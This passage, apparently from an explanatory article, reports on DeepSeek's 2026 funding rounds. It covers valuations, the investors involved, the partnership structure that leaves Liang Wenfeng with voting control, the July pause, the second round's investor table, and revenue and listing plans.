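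The Information also wrote that DeepSeek had earlier turned down "multiple funding offers" from top venture capital firms and technology companies. This was the source of the "multiple offers" in Quartz's summary. No report from early 2025 states as clearly that investors had made actual offers, but the opening of The Information's story gives no names, dates or terms.

### The first round

Investors quickly bid up DeepSeek's valuation. On 22 April The Information reported that Tencent and Alibaba were in talks to invest at a valuation of more than $20 billion. By 6 May, Reuters' *DeepSeek Targets $50 Billion Valuation in First Funding Round* (2026) put the figure at up to $50 billion. Two days later The Information reported that DeepSeek hoped to raise up to 50 billion yuan and that Liang planned to be the largest investor in the round.

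DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, put in about 20 billion yuan. Tencent invested about 10 billion and the battery maker CATL about 5 billion. The rest came from investors including NetEase, JD.com, the venture capital firms Monolith and IDG Capital, and China's national AI fund.

Several reports in May had described a much larger role for the state. The Financial Times' *DeepSeek nears $45bn valuation as China’s ‘Big Fund’ leads investment talks* cited four people who said that China's main state semiconductor fund was seeking to lead the round. Reuters' source instead named the national AI fund, whose main backer is the semiconductor fund, as a possible lead investor. Lazarus (2026) went further in *DeepSeek and China’s AI boom are increasingly powered by state money*, writing on 19 May that DeepSeek had just taken its first outside investment, with money from the Chinese government.

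But the round was still open on 19 May, and the AI fund eventually supplied about 2% of the money. Jiang (2026) reported in *How DeepSeek’s landmark funding cements founder’s grip amid heated AI rivalry* that Liang was the largest backer, contrary to earlier speculation about the semiconductor fund. The Financial Times may well have described the talks correctly at the time.

### Money without votes

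In 2025 Liang reportedly feared that outside shareholders would interfere. The terms of the first round gave most of them no way to do so. The Decoder's *DeepSeek takes outside money for the first time* describes the main terms, and Chinese company records name those involved. The arrangement depends on a limited partnership, in which one partner makes the decisions and the others only supply money.

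1. An investor pays into Hangzhou Chengli, a partnership set up for the round, and becomes a limited partner.
2. Chengli buys new shares in DeepSeek and appears in the company register as the shareholder.
3. Chengli's managing partner, Hangzhou Chengce, votes those shares. Liang owns 99% of Chengce, according to Yicai, a Chinese financial news outlet.
4. The investor accepts a five-year lock-up, a period in which it may not sell. The lock-up ends early if DeepSeek lists on a stock exchange, according to Zhidongxi, a Chinese technology site that summarised The Information's later reporting.

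Unlike the other investors, the national AI fund bought its shares directly and kept its votes. The register lists its stake as 0.28% of DeepSeek, which is too small to swing a vote. But the stake puts a state shareholder in the public register, something Liang had reportedly been wary of a year earlier.

Some investors' stakes were even more indirect. Anhui Korrun, a luggage maker, has a 0.0114% interest in DeepSeek through a subsidiary that invested in a private-equity fund, which in turn invested in Chengli.

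### How much the first investors bought

One source told Jiang that DeepSeek's post-money valuation was about 400 billion yuan. At that valuation, the 50 billion yuan raised would equal 12.5% of the company, with 5% for Liang's 20 billion and 7.5% for the outside investors' 30 billion.

Public filings suggest that DeepSeek's valuation was below 400 billion yuan and that outsiders bought more than 7.5%. Korrun told the stock exchange in July that the fund had paid 2.90 billion yuan for an indirect 0.8265% of DeepSeek, which implies a valuation of 350.88 billion yuan, as Baptista (2026) reported for Reuters. Caixin's *DeepSeek Reaches $52 Billion Valuation in Round Backed by Tencent, CATL* (2026) drew the same conclusion from the filing. The register is consistent with this valuation. According to Securities Times' *DeepSeek Completes First Funding Round* (2026, in Chinese), Chengli holds 8.52%,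 which with the AI fund's 0.28% makes 8.8%. At Korrun's price, 8.8% would cost about 31 billion yuan. Outsiders supplied about that much if the round came to 51 billion, the more precise total in Chinese reports, so they probably bought 8.8%.

It is unclear what Liang received for his 20 billion. DeepSeek's registered capital rose from 15 million yuan to 16.4475 million, and the shares of Chengli and the AI fund account for the whole increase. Liang may have put the money in without taking new shares, or he may have received shares that the July records do not show. If he took none, the new shares make up only 8.8% of DeepSeek, and the 12.5% calculation includes shares that were never issued.

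### Why Liang changed his mind

Liang has not publicly explained the reversal. In June The Information cited three people familiar with his thinking, who said he changed his mind because of the preview release of Mythos. This model, from the American company Anthropic, can find and exploit software vulnerabilities. Anthropic (2026) announced the preview on 7 April, ten days before the first report of DeepSeek's talks.

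Mythos came first, but only ten days before 17 April, when DeepSeek already had a target price and five people knew enough about the talks to describe them to reporters. Three hundred million dollars would also have been too little to raise in response to an alarming new rival. Mythos is a more convincing explanation for why the round became almost 25 times larger than for why it began.

In April the Financial Times' *DeepSeek targets $20bn valuation to stop poaching of staff* had given a different explanation. Two people familiar with the discussions said DeepSeek did not urgently need capital and mainly wanted to keep its researchers. AI companies often pay much of a researcher's salary in stock options, rights to buy shares later at a fixed price. Researchers can hardly judge what their options are worth if no outsider has ever bought a share. Rivals such as Moonshot, recently valued at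 $18 billion, did not have this problem.

Guo Daya, a leading author of the R1 paper, had gone to ByteDance, and Wang Bingxuan, who had helped train DeepSeek's models, had gone to Tencent. The same sources said that only a few researchers had left. *DeepSeek's Reported Door Opening for Outside Investors* (Liu, 2026) quotes an industry insider who also thought the aim was to price the options, but said the move came "too late".

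An account from one of the Financial Times' sources makes this explanation more persuasive for April. The source said Liang was considering a share buyback, or a formula based on the company's performance, in case he could not agree terms with investors. Either would have put a price on the shares without raising money, and a buyback would have cost DeepSeek money.

The Information's first report mentioned computing resources as well as pay. In May, Reuters' sources said DeepSeek would spend $3 billion to $4 billion on computing capacity and employee benefits. Someone considering an investment told the Financial Times that Liang might raise more for future computing now that the valuation was so much higher.

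The higher valuation let Liang raise the money while giving up far less of DeepSeek. The outsiders' 31 billion yuan (about $4.6 billion) bought less than a tenth of the company, but would have bought nearly half at the original $10 billion valuation. Liang probably first wanted a price for his employees' shares, then found that investors would pay enough to finance a much larger expansion. Mythos and the cost of chips gave him reasons to accept.

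### The leaked remarks and the July suspension

DeepSeek started raising money again within weeks. By July it was seeking at least 10 billion yuan more, at a valuation of at least 480 billion yuan before the new investment. Then remarks attributed to Liang at a meeting with first-round investors went viral in China. On 25 July Fortune carried a Bloomberg report that DeepSeek had suspended the round, but that negotiations could still change and the round might still go ahead.

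Liang's frustration over the posts was reportedly part of the reason for the pause. Reuters could not immediately verify the report, and DeepSeek did not immediately answer Bloomberg's questions about the transcript or the fundraising. Neither Liang nor the company is known to have confirmed the transcript.

Liang probably did hold such a meeting. In June, one of Jiang's sources described an online meeting in May at which Liang told investors that DeepSeek was interested only in making its models more intelligent. But this does not show whether the circulating text recorded his words accurately, and a leaked transcript can contain mistakes or additions even if most of it is genuine.

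On 5 August, Zhang (2026), in *China’s DeepSeek Restarts Paused Second Fundraiser at Pre-Money Valuation of USD74.1 Billion*, relayed a report by the Chinese magazine Caijing that the paused round had resumed, with a target of 50 billion yuan at a pre-money valuation of about 500 billion yuan. Zhang puts the suspension about a month earlier, but a couple of weeks is more likely, since Bloomberg was reporting the suspension as news on 25 July.

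### The second round

On 23 October, TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly raises $15 billion ahead of potential Shanghai IPO* (2026) cited a Wall Street Journal report that DeepSeek had completed the round and nearly doubled its original target. The Information's *Behind DeepSeek’s $16 Billion Funding* described the investors in detail a week later. Zhidongxi's summary gave the total as 105.5 billion yuan from nearly 30 investors.

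DeepSeek had doubled the target partly because chip prices had risen. While it was negotiating, the price in China of a server with eight of Nvidia's B300 chips rose from about 15 million yuan to 19 million, more than five times what a similar server cost in most countries. At the new price, 105.5 billion yuan would buy about 5,600 servers, down from about 7,000. DeepSeek was also preparing in case an AI bubble burst and money became harder to raise.

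Investors had little bargaining power. STAR Market Daily, a Chinese financial outlet, reported that DeepSeek vetted the people and companies behind the funds and rejected one backer whom several funds had wanted as a client. Some investors asked for better terms but found the terms were not negotiable. One state-owned investor stayed out because its rules barred it from investing through such a structure.

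The second round used another partnership, Hangzhou Chengyan, which has the same managing partner as Chengli. Its investors have no votes either, according to Tide News' *DeepSeek's Second Funding Round Completed* (2026, in Chinese). In November the register listed Chengyan as a 17.3% shareholder in DeepSeek and named the 31 new partners behind it. Some of these partners are different funds that belong to the same group.

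The register lists each partner's percentage of Chengyan but not the amount it paid. Tencent's 9.5653% corresponds to a reported 10 billion yuan, so the other amounts can be calculated. The table combines these amounts with the sums reported for the first round.

| Investor | First round, billion yuan | Second round, billion yuan |
|---|---|---|
| Liang Wenfeng | About 20 | None reported |
| Tencent | 10 | 10 |
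| CATL and its chairman | 5 | 10 |
| Monolith | 3 | 7.5 |
| China Mobile | None reported | 8 |
| CITIC Securities | None reported | 8 |
| Fund linked to China Life | None reported | 5 |
| China Telecom | None reported | 3 |
| National AI fund | About 1 | About 1 |
| All investors, including others | About 51 | About 105.5 |

State-linked investors supplied about 27% of the second round, compared with 2% of the first. Most of that came from the two telecoms companies, CITIC Securities and the China Life fund.

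Yicai's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser* gives a post-money valuation of 615.5 billion yuan, or $91.7 billion, and other outlets repeat it. That figure may be 10 billion yuan too high, because the reported pre-money valuation of 500 billion plus the 105.5 billion raised comes to 605.5 billion. National Business Daily reported that registered capital had risen to 19.9187 million yuan, which makes the newly issued shares 17.43% of the company. Dividing 105.5 billion by 17.43% also gives about 605 billion.

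The new shares exceed Chengyan's stake by about 0.16% of DeepSeek. Roughly 1 billion yuan would have bought that much, so the national AI fund probably invested directly again.

If the older holdings changed only through dilution, outsiders now own about 25% of DeepSeek, and Liang's interest has fallen to about 67%. The Financial Times put it at 89.5% before the first round. His control has barely changed, because he also decides how the two partnerships vote. The AI fund, with about 0.4%, is the only new investor that votes its own shares.

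### The investors who had asked in 2025

The reported first-round investors and the 31 partners in Chengyan do not include Alibaba, China Investment Corporation or the National Social Security Fund, the three investors that The Information had named in February 2025. Alibaba came closest, reportedly holding talks in April 2026, but no account explains why they did not lead to an investment. Two affiliates of CICC took part in the second round, but CICC is an investment bank, not China Investment Corporation.

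A small indirect holding is still possible, because several partners are funds with their own investors. Thirteen listed companies invested in Monolith's fund, including Zijin Mining and the bubble-tea chain Mixue.

Tencent, by contrast, has put in 20 billion yuan over the two rounds, more than any other outside investor.

### Revenue, losses and a possible listing

DeepSeek's sales are still tiny compared with the money it has raised. The Information reported revenue of 475 million yuan for the first seven months of 2026, and a net loss. In July, Yang, Liu and Osawa reported annualised revenue of nearly $500 million in *DeepSeek’s Annualized Revenue Nears $500 Million, Boosting Fundraise and IPO Plans*. Annualised revenue is normally a recent month's sales multiplied by twelve, so $500 million a year would mean about 280 million yuan in a single month, more than half of the seven-month total.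 Either sales rose very steeply, or the two figures measure different things.

Sacra, a firm that researches private companies, puts DeepSeek's gross margin on access to its models through other companies' software at 82.9% for the same seven months. Gross margin excludes research costs, so DeepSeek could still have lost money overall.

DeepSeek is also preparing to sell shares to the public. In September it hired Yan Wentao, a former venture capital partner, as its first chief financial officer. Yicai's Chinese report of 19 November cited market talk that DeepSeek had chosen CITIC Securities to prepare a listing on Shanghai's STAR Market, with a filing by the end of 2026 and trading in 2027. According to Tide News, a source confirmed to National Business Daily that DeepSeek had chosen CITIC Securities, but did not confirm the dates. A listing in 2027 would end the five-year lock-up after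 little more than a year, although the stock exchange's own rules might still make investors wait to sell. It would also give DeepSeek's venture capital backers the exit that Liang had complained about in 2023.
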